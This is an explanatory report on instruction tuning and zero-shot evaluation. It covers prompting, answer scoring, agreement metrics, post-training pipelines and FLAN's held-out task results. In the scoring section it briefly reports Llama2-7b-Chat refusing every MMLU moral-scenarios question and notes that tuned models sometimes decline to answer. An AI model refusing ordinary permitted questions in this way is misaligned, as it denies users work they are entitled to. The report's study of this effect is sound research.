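# Instruction Tuning, Zero-Shot Performance and Socially Nuanced Tasks

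## Language models, prompts and how answers are scored

Instruction tuning takes a language model that has learned only to predict text and trains it on many existing tasks, each phrased as an instruction with its answer, so that the model also does better on tasks outside its training. How much this helps, and whether it helps with tasks that require social understanding, such as judging whether a request is polite, depends partly on how researchers pose questions to the model and score its answers.

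### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

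The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of unlabeled text, and after each prediction the training program shifts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model at this stage is called a pretrained model, or base model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

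Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Around 2020 this usually meant one dataset for one task, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The result is a specialist, such as a classifier that only sorts requests by politeness. Specialists score well, but every new task needs a new dataset. Brown and colleagues also worried that a model can exploit accidental regularities in a narrow dataset.

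### Why a pretrained model may not answer

Instead of using a specialist, someone can simply ask a language model. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could label requests between Wikipedia contributors as polite, neutral or impolite. In one request, an editor wants help with the dermatology pages and asks whether the reader would be willing to join in. A prompt (the text a model receives) could contain this request followed by the line "Is this request polite, neutral or impolite?"

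A pretrained model continues a prompt as if it were the opening of a document, even when a person would read it as a question. The likely continuation depends on the kind of document that opens this way. On a discussion page, the next lines might be a volunteer's offer to help with dermatology, while in a workbook they might be exercise two. The word "polite" is one possible continuation among many, and if it appears, the text may well continue after it.

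In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) had the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a bill about internet gambling, a plant-breeding convention and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training after pretraining, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, but in the pretrained model's output a scoring program has to find it among a lot of unrelated web-style text.

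This problem can arise even in a task that looks like pure text prediction, such as the LAMBADA test, which asks for the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues point out that nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a language model spreads probability over longer continuations that are good English but count as errors.

### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

One remedy is to put solved examples in the prompt. A few-shot prompt for the politeness task would contain several labeled requests, followed by the new request without a label. This pattern makes a one-word label by far the most likely continuation. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the new request. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit into the roughly 2,000 tokens that GPT-3 could process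 at once.

The examples made a large difference on some tasks. GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot and 41.5% few-shot on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, and went from 14.6% to 29.9% on Natural Questions, which draws on Wikipedia. The gain was much smaller on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.2%. On LAMBADA, accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% with several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. A single example lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because one example is not enough to establish a pattern.

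Researchers developed instruction tuning to address this lag of zero-shot behind few-shot performance. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, observed the lag in GPT-3's results on reading comprehension, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They suggested that an instruction without solved examples is too unlike the text a model meets in pretraining. The scores alone cannot confirm this explanation, because solved examples may convey something about the task itself as well as the format of the answer.

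Examples are not a dependable fix either. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the model Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders and had it answer 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This shows that few-shot accuracy can depend on the order of the examples, though five orders and one model are not enough to tell how large the effect usually is.

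Some pretrained models still have this trouble in 2026. *It's All Training* (2026) describes two small models of 600 million weights, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. Neither gave valid multiple-choice answers until it had further training. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), six of eight pretrained models scored zero on a test of calling software tools unless the researchers wrapped them in a helper program, while two pretrained Qwen3.5 models produced usable calls without it. The difference depends on the pretraining text. If that text already contains instructions with answers, a model can pick up the format before anyone tunes it, so "pretrained" may not mean the same thing in 2026 as it did for GPT-3.

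### Two ways of reading off an answer

To score a model on a benchmark, researchers need one label per item, but the model produces probabilities and text. They get the label either by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers or by parsing the text it generates.

To answer multiple-choice questions with GPT-3, Brown and colleagues computed the probability of each permitted completion after the question and chose the most likely. Long completions get lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so the researchers usually compared likelihood per token. On three datasets, they got better results by dividing a completion's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are common regardless of the question.

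The procedure always yields a permitted label, even from a model that would never have written one. However, Wei and colleagues point out that probability can split among different ways of saying the same thing. Suppose a model gives 0.20 to "polite", 0.15 to "courteous", 0.10 to "friendly" and 0.25 to "neutral" after the dermatology request. "Neutral" wins among the permitted words, although 0.45 of the probability went to some version of "polite". Wei and colleagues addressed this by listing the permitted answers in the prompt.

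Parsing is closer to how people use a model, but someone has to write the rule that finds the answer. Verma generated one set of answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored the same text with three plausible rules. Taking the last number in the response gave 90.37%, and accepting only a number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a rule that took the last capital letter of a long answer put three systems below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, which is usually a sign that the scoring is broken.

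The two methods can also give different results for the same model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the option letter a model gave the highest probability at the start of its reply matched the option it chose in the text. For Llama2-7b-Chat, a small 2023 model, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text. Tuned models often open with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the first token then carries little information. The mismatch fell to 13.2% in the largest Llama 2 model. *Look at the Text* (2024) found a wider accuracy gap for Gemma-7b-Inst, 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text, and almost none for one version of Mistral.

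Scoring a model's written answers sometimes gives a lower result than scoring its answer probabilities. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its text score collapsed there while its probability score did not. Such refusals are an obvious risk in tasks about hate speech or insults.

Lambert notes that probability scoring is more common for pretrained models, which lack the question-and-answer format, and that generated answers are standard for models with further training, increasingly with written-out reasoning before the answer. This convention suits each kind of model but makes the two kinds hard to compare. A study that scores the pretrained model by probabilities and the tuned one by its text changes both the model and the scoring method. If it scores both by text, some of the tuned model's lead may come simply from answering in a form that the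 parser accepts.

The valid-answer rate, the share of outputs that are one of the permitted answers, helps to separate these effects, and *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy. Suppose a model gives a valid answer to 60 of 100 requests and 45 of those answers are right. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) counts unreadable answers as wrong, so the model would score 45%. For multiple-choice items, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) instead has a second model try to resolve an unreadable answer, and excludes the item if that fails. If all 40 such items were excluded, the score would be 75%. The first score equals the second multiplied by the valid-answer rate (0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45). If tuning raised the valid-answer rate to 100% without changing the model's judgement, the first score would rise by 30 points to 75% and the second would stay the same.

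Ziems and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by offering lettered options, telling models to choose one even when uncertain, and steering the output towards the permitted letters. This makes the labels easier to compare, but it also hides how often a model would have hedged or refused without these constraints.

### Accuracy, macro F1, chance and kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's label matches the gold label, the answer that the dataset counts as correct. Gold labels usually come from human annotators, who do not always agree with one another. Accuracy is easy to grasp and easy to inflate when one label is much more common than the rest. Suppose a model labels 100 requests, of which 80 are neutral:

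| Gold label | Model: polite | Model: neutral | Model: impolite | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Polite | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral | 1 | 78 | 1 | 80 |
| Impolite | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 3 | 95 | 2 | 100 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal and add up to 2 + 78 + 1 = 81, so accuracy is 81%. Yet the model correctly labeled only two of the ten polite requests and one of the ten impolite ones.

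Macro F1 brings this out. For each class, precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that were right, and recall is the share of the items with that gold label that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false labels + misses)

For "polite" there are 2 hits, 1 false label and 8 misses, so F1 is 4/13, or 0.31. F1 is 156/175, or 0.89, for "neutral" and 2/12, or 0.17, for "impolite". Macro F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.46 (often written as 46), so each class has equal weight however few items it has. Ziems and colleagues preferred it to accuracy because their datasets had very different numbers of labels.

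Any such score needs to be compared with a chance baseline, the score a procedure would get without understanding the text. Random guessing among three labels is right a third of the time. A program that always answers "neutral" would reach 80% accuracy on the table above, one point less than the model, but its macro F1 would be only 30. If the three classes were of equal size, the same program would get an F1 of 0.5 for one class and zero for the other two, which gives a macro F1 of 16.7. Two small models in the study by Ziems and colleagues scored exactly 16.7 on a three-way empathy task where random guessing would get 33.3. A score that far below chance suggests that a model gave nearly every item the same label, rather than that it systematically reversed the empathy labels.

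Cohen's kappa builds the correction for chance into the score. It compares the observed agreement between two labellers, here the model and the gold labels, with the agreement to expect if each kept its own label frequencies but assigned the labels independently of the text:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, 10% of the gold labels and 3% of the model's labels are "polite", so the two would agree on "polite" by chance in 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003 of cases. Adding the other two classes gives a total chance agreement of 0.003 + 0.760 + 0.002 = 0.765. Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.765) / (1 − 0.765), or 0.19. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the program that always answers "neutral" gives 0. Ziems and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.15 as poor, 0.20 as fair, 0.45 as moderate and 0.65 as good, so the model with 81% accuracy is near the boundary between poor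 and fair.

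## What instruction tuning is and how it is done

Instruction tuning is supervised training on many tasks worded as instructions. Wei and colleagues applied it to a Google model in 2021 and called the result FLAN (Finetuned Language Net).

### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Single-task fine-tuning also changes the weights, but the resulting model, such as a film review classifier, needs no instruction because it has only one task. When training mixes several tasks, the same review might require a sentiment label, a summary or a translation, so the model can predict the right answer only if it uses the instruction.

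Researchers had trained models on many tasks before FLAN, usually without instructions. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, mixed translation, summarisation, question answering and other tasks in one training run. A short tag identified the dataset each input came from. Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The T5 prompt starts with "cb", a dataset's abbreviated name, followed by the two sentences. The FLAN prompt gives the same sentences and adds the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" A tag doesn't help with a new task, because the model was not trained on that task's tag.

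The T5 experiments also had a different goal, which was to do well on the tasks in the mixture rather than on unseen ones. In one experiment, the researchers left a task out of the mixture but then fine-tuned the model on that task before testing it. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 71.68, compared with 71.36 for ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Broad training evidently did not hinder the model from learning a further task from labelled examples. The experiment could not show how well the model would have performed without those examples, which FLAN was built to test.

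Prompting does not change a model's weights, so the person writing the prompt has to adapt to the model. Prompts for GPT-3 imitate text that might have appeared in its pretraining data, such as a quiz question followed by "answer:". Instruction tuning instead adapts the model to the way people ask for things. Before tuning, FLAN's base model was asked to translate "The dog runs" into French and wrote "The dog runs after the cat".

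Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce answers supplied in the training data, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses answers the model writes itself. People compare some of these answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Developers often use both methods on one model. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which tuning with human feedback gave strong results on open-ended requests but lowered scores on many traditional language tasks. A chat model's score on a labelling task can therefore reflect RLHF as well as instruction tuning.

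### From a dataset row to a training pair

Wei and colleagues converted 62 public research datasets because writing new data for dozens of tasks would have been expensive. They sorted the datasets into twelve task clusters, including translation, reading comprehension, summarisation and sentiment analysis. The sentiment analysis cluster, which has four datasets, is the closest to the social tasks in this report. None of the 62 datasets is labelled for politeness, empathy or hate.

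The researchers wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset rather than for each cluster, because the wording has to fit the material. A question about a film review does not suit a Yelp restaurant review. Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task, for example by asking the model to write a review instead of classifying one. During training, a program picks one of the ten at random for each row.

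Suppose a sentiment dataset contains the invented review "A warm, funny film that earns its ending", with the label 1 for positive. The row could become either of these training pairs:

| | Ordinary template | Reversed template |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A warm, funny film that earns its ending. Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative? Options: positive, negative | Write a positive movie review. |
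| Target | positive | A warm, funny film that earns its ending. |

The program first replaces the number 1 with a word, since the model has to answer in text, and then fills in the template. For a classification task, it also adds the list of permitted answers. It doesn't add a list to a request to write a review, because many answers would be acceptable.

Practice with these lists may raise a model's valid-answer rate even if its judgement of sentiment stays the same.

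### What the model learns to predict

The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but the program normally counts only the answer. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, explains the reason: the model should learn to write replies, not to predict what users will say. The formula in *Enemray* (2026), on models for the Hassaniya variety of Arabic, comes to this:

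loss = −(1 / N) × Σ log P(answer token | instruction, input, earlier answer tokens)

The program adds up the logarithms over the N tokens of the answer. If the answer is the single token "positive" and the model gives it a probability of 0.30, the loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. When training has raised the probability to 0.90, the loss is 0.11. The instruction affects all of these probabilities, but the loss doesn't include predictions of the instruction's own tokens.

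In the Agaram model, the counted tokens include a marker for the end of the reply, so the model also learns when to stop, unlike the pretrained Llama model in the earlier example about George W. Bush.

Because the formula averages over tokens, a long answer has more influence than a short one. A 200-token summary adds 200 terms to the sum, while a one-token sentiment label adds one, so a mixture may contain many one-word labels that have little effect on the weights. For this reason, the Agaram developers compared their data mixtures by counted tokens rather than by number of examples. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training chat models and agents, the category with the most examples supplies a much smaller share of the tokens than of the examples.

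### How often each dataset appears

The datasets differ enormously in size. If the program drew rows at random from all of them together, the largest would crowd out the rest. If it drew equally from every dataset, it would repeat the small ones so often that the model might memorise them. FLAN uses a compromise from the T5 work, which is to sample in proportion to size but ignore any rows above a cap K:

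weight of dataset m = min(nₘ, K) / Σ min(nᵢ, K)

where nₘ is the number of rows in dataset m and the sum runs over all datasets. With K = 3,000, datasets of 30,000, 3,000 and 300 rows count as 3,000, 3,000 and 300, which add up to 6,300. The weights are then 3,000/6,300, 3,000/6,300 and 300/6,300:

| Rows in dataset | No cap | Cap of 3,000 | Equal weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30,000 | 90.1% | 47.6% | 33.3% |
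| 3,000 | 9.0% | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 300 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 33.3% |

In 100,000 draws, equal weights would show the model each row of the smallest dataset about 111 times. With the cap, the model sees each row of the smallest dataset and the 3,000-row dataset about 16 times, and each row of the largest dataset between one and two times.

The T5 paper compared these options. On GLUE, another set of language-understanding tasks, equal weights gave an average of 76.13, while capped mixtures scored between 79.83 and 81.67 depending on K. Most tasks did best at an intermediate value of K, but English-to-French translation, which had a vast amount of data, kept improving as K rose. The caps ranged from about 65,000 to 2 million rows, and the mixture included unlabelled text, so the results support using a cap, but not specifically FLAN's value of 3,000.

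Wei and colleagues kept at most 30,000 rows from any dataset and set K, the limit used to calculate the weights, to 3,000. Every dataset with 3,000 rows or more therefore had the same weight, and a cluster's share depended mostly on how many datasets it contained. For example, summarisation had eleven datasets, while sentiment analysis had four.

### Training settings and cost

FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a model with 137 billion weights pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. About 90% of this text was in English. Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned the model for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, limiting inputs to 1,024 tokens and answers to 256. One run took about 60 hours on 128 cores of TPUv3, a Google chip for machine learning.

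Multiplying the number of tuning steps by the tokens in each step gives about 246 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the pretraining text. Most of FLAN's abilities after tuning therefore plausibly came from pretraining, although a small amount of data can still change a model's behaviour a great deal.

### Reformatted datasets and written replies

The term "instruction tuning" also covers training on quite different data. In the supervised stage of InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models from 2022, annotators wrote the reply they wanted to each request. A request might be to draft a difficult email to a landlord, and the reply might run to several paragraphs. Later chat models followed this pattern.

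FLAN's data have about 620 templates, each used for thousands of rows, and most classification answers are a word or short phrase with a gold label. In a collection of written requests, the wording changes with nearly every example, and a request may have many good replies. Training on FLAN-type data gives a model direct practice in choosing from a set of labels, while training on written replies gives it practice in working out what a person wants but may include very little classification. A result for one type of data may therefore not hold for the other. This matters especially for social tasks, because a model that has learned to write a considerate reply may not have learned to assign the empathy label that a panel of annotators would choose.

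Research collections grew quickly after FLAN. Longpre and colleagues count about 1,600 tasks in Super-Natural Instructions, released in April 2022, and 1,836 in their own Flan 2022 collection. They also list two collections from December 2022, with 64,000 and 82,000 examples, that relied on language models to generate the data, an approach that has since become common. In the generated part of the Agaram data, a "teacher" model, most often Google's Gemma-4-31B, wrote the replies. A student model trained on such replies learns the teacher's judgements, including any mistakes the developers don't filter out.

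### Supervised instruction data in 2025 and 2026

Developers now call this step supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and treat it as one part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. Two other methods often follow it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the better one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, checks them with a fixed rule instead of the reward model used in RLHF. Such a rule can confirm that a sum is right or that a program passes its tests, but it is harder to write one that judges whether a reply is tactful.

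*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such process in detail. The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI, released the data and the intermediate models along with the finished ones. The 7-billion-weight Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on 2.27 million SFT examples, about two thirds of which concern mathematics or code. The developers collected prompts from existing datasets and had two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write most of the reasoning and answers. For some programming prompts, they generated up to 16 solutions and kept those that passed automatic tests.

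The SFT model got worse when the team trained it further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model. It improved when they paired those answers with poorer ones from a much smaller Qwen model and used the pairs for DPO. FLAN supplied 19,660 of the 200,000 prompts at this stage, but its gold labels no longer served as answers because the two Qwen models wrote both replies in each pair.

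Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary conversation, has a different mixture. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused this mixture, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the SFT examples come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 228,000 teach the model to call software tools. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes similarly broad SFT data for an NVIDIA model, ranging from mathematics and software engineering to role-playing and creative writing.

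SFT usually comes first, but the steps after it vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) sets out the order for the OLMo and Apertus models, and NVIDIA's reports *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) do so for two of its own:

| Model | Post-training steps, in order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |
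| Nemotron 3 Super | SFT, RLVR, reinforcement learning on software engineering, RLHF |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | SFT in two stages, RLVR, then training on feedback from specialist versions of the model |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | RLVR only |

The last row shows that SFT is not strictly necessary, but the Olmo team built RL-Zero to study how pretraining data affect reinforcement learning, and their main models all go through SFT. *Rufus-Air* calls SFT "not merely a warm-up" because it brings out much of a model's capability and sets the level from which reinforcement learning starts. Its recipe uses 9.01 million examples with 44.5 billion tokens, about 180 times as many tokens as FLAN processed during tuning.

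How much each step contributes depends on the test. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. On the MMLU knowledge questions, it scored 74.9, 74.8 and 77.8 at the same stages. Comparing only the base model with the finished one would credit instruction tuning with gains that came from reinforcement learning. Researchers can separate the two when a release includes a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from every stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe such releases.

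Olmo 3 is another recent model trained on instructions before any tuning. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in roughly the last 100 billion tokens of its main pretraining to prepare the model for the later steps.

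## What counts as an unseen task, and what FLAN showed

The claim that instruction tuning helps with unseen tasks depends on what counts as unseen. Suppose a task mixture contains IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Researchers could test the model on IMDB reviews they had kept back, or on restaurant reviews from Yelp. They could also remove every sentiment dataset from the mixture before training and test the model on sentiment. All three tests use unseen material, but they differ a lot in difficulty.

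### Three meanings of "unseen"

With new IMDB reviews, only the examples are new. The model was trained on this exact task, so a good score shows ordinary supervised learning. With Yelp, the dataset is new, so the model has to handle a different subject and vocabulary, but it has already learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. If the training mixture contains no sentiment data, the task type is new, and the model has to infer what to do from the instruction.

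Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured all three levels of generalisation in *OPT-IML*. They gathered 1,991 tasks from eight existing collections and sorted them into more than 100 categories. They kept some categories out of training entirely, divided others between training and testing, and held back test examples from some of the training tasks. Their tuned versions of Meta's OPT models generalised at every level.

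Whether a test involves a new dataset or a new task type depends on how finely researchers sort the tasks. Iyer and colleagues merged "hate speech detection" with "toxic language detection", so testing a model on hate speech after tuning it on toxic comments involves only a new dataset. If the categories had stayed separate, the same score would have counted as generalisation to a new task type.

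### Holding out a whole cluster

Wei and colleagues chose the strictest of these meanings for FLAN. A dataset counts as unseen only if the model's tuning included no dataset from any cluster it belongs to. Bosma and Wei (2021) explain in *Introducing FLAN* that practice on one question-answering dataset might help with another, which would distort the result.

The rule requires a separate model for each cluster under test. To test natural language inference (NLI), the researchers removed all seven NLI datasets and tuned the base model on other clusters. To test sentiment analysis, they started again from the base model and left out the four sentiment datasets. "FLAN" is therefore several models, and its published scores come from different ones.

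In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) tested T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, using a design that required less compute. They trained one main model and held out four task types at once: NLI, coreference resolution (working out whom or what a word refers to), sentence completion, and identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. They could then test a single model on several new task types, but they had to leave all of them out of its training mixture.

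Either design is difficult to apply to a current chat model. For example, removing every request that involves sentiment from Olmo 3's pretraining and tuning data would be much harder than removing four named datasets.

### Where clusters overlap

Some task types are so similar that holding out one cluster isn't enough. If two sentences are paraphrases, each follows from the other, so training on paraphrase detection is partly training on NLI. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded the paraphrase cluster from training when they tested NLI, and vice versa. They also excluded the cluster that combines reading comprehension with common sense when they tested either skill.

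When Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on natural language inference (NLI), they left some related tasks in its training data, including commonsense datasets in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a text. Webson and colleagues held sentence completion out of T0's training because it might be too similar to NLI. NLI therefore counts as an unseen task for FLAN by FLAN's own standard, but might not by T0's. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping of tasks is partly subjective, and note that sentiment analysis could count as a small part of reading comprehension. Webson and colleagues call task categories "fuzzy" and sorted theirs by format more than by skill.

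Datasets in different clusters can also share source material. QNLI, one of the NLI datasets, reuses questions and passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. FLAN's rule allows a model to train on SQuAD before a test on QNLI. Iyer and colleagues ruled out such pairs by requiring that training and test tasks come from different sources. They also searched for any run of 13 words or word pieces that appeared in both the training and test data. They inspected by hand about 14,000 pairs of tasks in which more than 1% of the test examples overlapped with the training data.

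But a shared source doesn't always help. WNLI, in the NLI cluster, and WSC273, in the coreference cluster, both draw on the same collection of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns. WNLI could remain in the training mixture when the researchers tested FLAN on WSC273, yet the model scored 80.8%, compared with 81.0% before tuning.

### Gains over the untuned model

The best way to measure the effect of tuning is to compare FLAN with LaMDA-PT, the same model before tuning. The table uses results from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2022), the conference version of the FLAN paper. FLAN's scores are means over up to ten templates, so they estimate how well the model would do with a typical instruction. The last column gives the score of a model fine-tuned on the task itself.

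| Accuracy, % | Random guessing | Untuned, zero-shot | Untuned, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenBookQA | 25.0 | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| ANLI R1 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 57.4 |
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| StoryCloze | 50.0 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 89.2 |

OpenBookQA consists of science questions with four options. Tuning raised the score by 35.6 points, while putting ten solved examples in the untuned model's prompt raised it by only 8.8. ANLI R1 is the first round of an NLI dataset that people wrote by testing items against a model to find ones it got wrong. Solved examples didn't help on ANLI R1, and FLAN gained 8.1 points but was only about 14 points above guessing.

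In SST-2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. This task shows the largest gain in the table, but the untuned model started barely above chance, and five solved examples were enough to bring it to 92.3%. Tuning gave the model about the same accuracy without examples. StoryCloze, in which the model chooses the right ending to a four-sentence story, is the only one of the four tasks on which FLAN beat the fine-tuned model. That model was BERT-large, which is far smaller and older than FLAN.

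FLAN's average score beat the untuned model's on 31 of the paper's 36 tests of language understanding, including all the tests for NLI, sentiment and paraphrase. Translation also improved. From French to English, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 7.2 to 35.5, compared with 34.7 for the untuned model given five solved examples. These results come from the largest model, tuned on a broad mixture of tasks. Gains were smaller with fewer task clusters, and tuning made small models worse.

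FLAN and the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, received different prompts. Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA-PT scored near zero on most tasks that require written output when given FLAN's instructions, so they used the prompts that Brown and colleagues had written for GPT-3, unchanged. These prompts suit LaMDA-PT better than FLAN's instructions, but better wording might have raised its scores further. On SST-2, GPT-3 scored 71.6% zero-shot, about 20 points above LaMDA-PT's 51.0%. LaMDA-PT was also tested with only one wording per dataset, so we can't tell how typical its score is.

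Webson and colleagues instead gave T0 and its untuned base model identical prompts. T0 did better on every dataset in the four held-out task types. Only the training differs in this comparison, but the untuned model is at a disadvantage because it has had no practice with instructions. Since the two studies have different weaknesses and both found gains, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

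### The count against GPT-3

Bosma and Wei report that FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks. For each dataset, they used the template that scored best on development data, usually 200 labelled examples that they had set aside. If FLAN's scores are averaged over templates instead, the count is 19. The difference is Winogrande, a coreference test on which FLAN scored 71.2% with the chosen template and 67.3% on average, compared with GPT-3's 70.2%.

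The choice of template matters more for the size of some leads. On CommitmentBank, an NLI dataset, FLAN scored 64.1% on average across templates and 83.9% with the chosen one. The test has only 56 items, and the standard deviation across templates was 14.7 points. On ANLI R1, however, FLAN scored 46.4% with the chosen template, slightly below its average.

The model sees no solved examples, but the researchers use labelled ones to choose its prompt, so there is some disagreement over whether this still counts as zero-shot. Webson and colleagues avoided the practice because it leaks information from the evaluation data, and instead reported the median over all their prompts.

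However, GPT-3's published scores also come from a single wording per dataset, and Webson and colleagues suspected that Brown and colleagues had tuned these wordings by hand. Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 with ten wordings on RTE, a two-way NLI test. The wording from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, while the other nine scored close to chance, with a median of 52.96%. If GPT-3's published scores reflect its best wording, it is fairer to compare them with FLAN's best template than with FLAN's average.

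A larger problem is that GPT-3 and FLAN differ in more than tuning. GPT-3 has more weights and different pretraining data, and LaMDA-PT already beat it on six of the 25 datasets before any tuning. One of the six is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, on which the untuned model scored 81.0% and GPT-3 scored 60.5%. FLAN averaged 80.2%, so BoolQ counts as a win over GPT-3 even though tuning slightly lowered the average score. The rise from six wins to 20 is therefore better evidence about instruction tuning than the count of 20 alone.

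### Tasks that did not improve

The gains nearly disappear in commonsense reasoning and coreference. Wei and colleagues compared FLAN with GPT-3 on seven such tasks, and only three improved on the untuned model:

| Task | What the model chooses | Untuned | FLAN, mean | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StoryCloze | Ending of a short story | 79.5 | 92.2 | +12.7 |
| COPA | Likelier cause or effect of an event | 90.0 | 90.6 | +0.6 |
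| PIQA | Way to reach a practical goal | 80.3 | 80.9 | +0.6 |
| WSC273 | Person or thing a pronoun refers to | 81.0 | 80.8 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | Continuation of a passage | 57.0 | 56.4 | −0.6 |
| Winogrande | Person or thing that fits a gap | 68.3 | 67.3 | −1.0 |
| ReCoRD | Name missing from a news passage | 87.8 | 67.8 | −20.0 |

Even three is generous. The COPA test has 100 items, so a gain of 0.6 points is less than one question, and PIQA's gain is smaller than the standard deviation across templates. StoryCloze is the only clear improvement. (DPR, a further coreference dataset without a GPT-3 score, rose from 54.6% to 60.3%.)

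Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by the form of the tasks. HellaSwag, PIQA, ReCoRD, WSC273 and Winogrande all essentially involve finding the best continuation of a text, which a pretrained model already does. An instruction such as "How does the sentence end?" adds little to the unfinished sentence, so learning to follow instructions helps little. By contrast, two sentences side by side don't show that the task is to decide whether one follows from the other.

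T0 provided a test of this idea, because it also scored below GPT-3 on HellaSwag and Winogrande. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's. The instructions were therefore harmful on HellaSwag, which is more than the explanation requires. Removing them from the Winogrande prompts made no substantial difference, so they may well have been redundant, but that does not explain why T0 scored below GPT-3 on that task.

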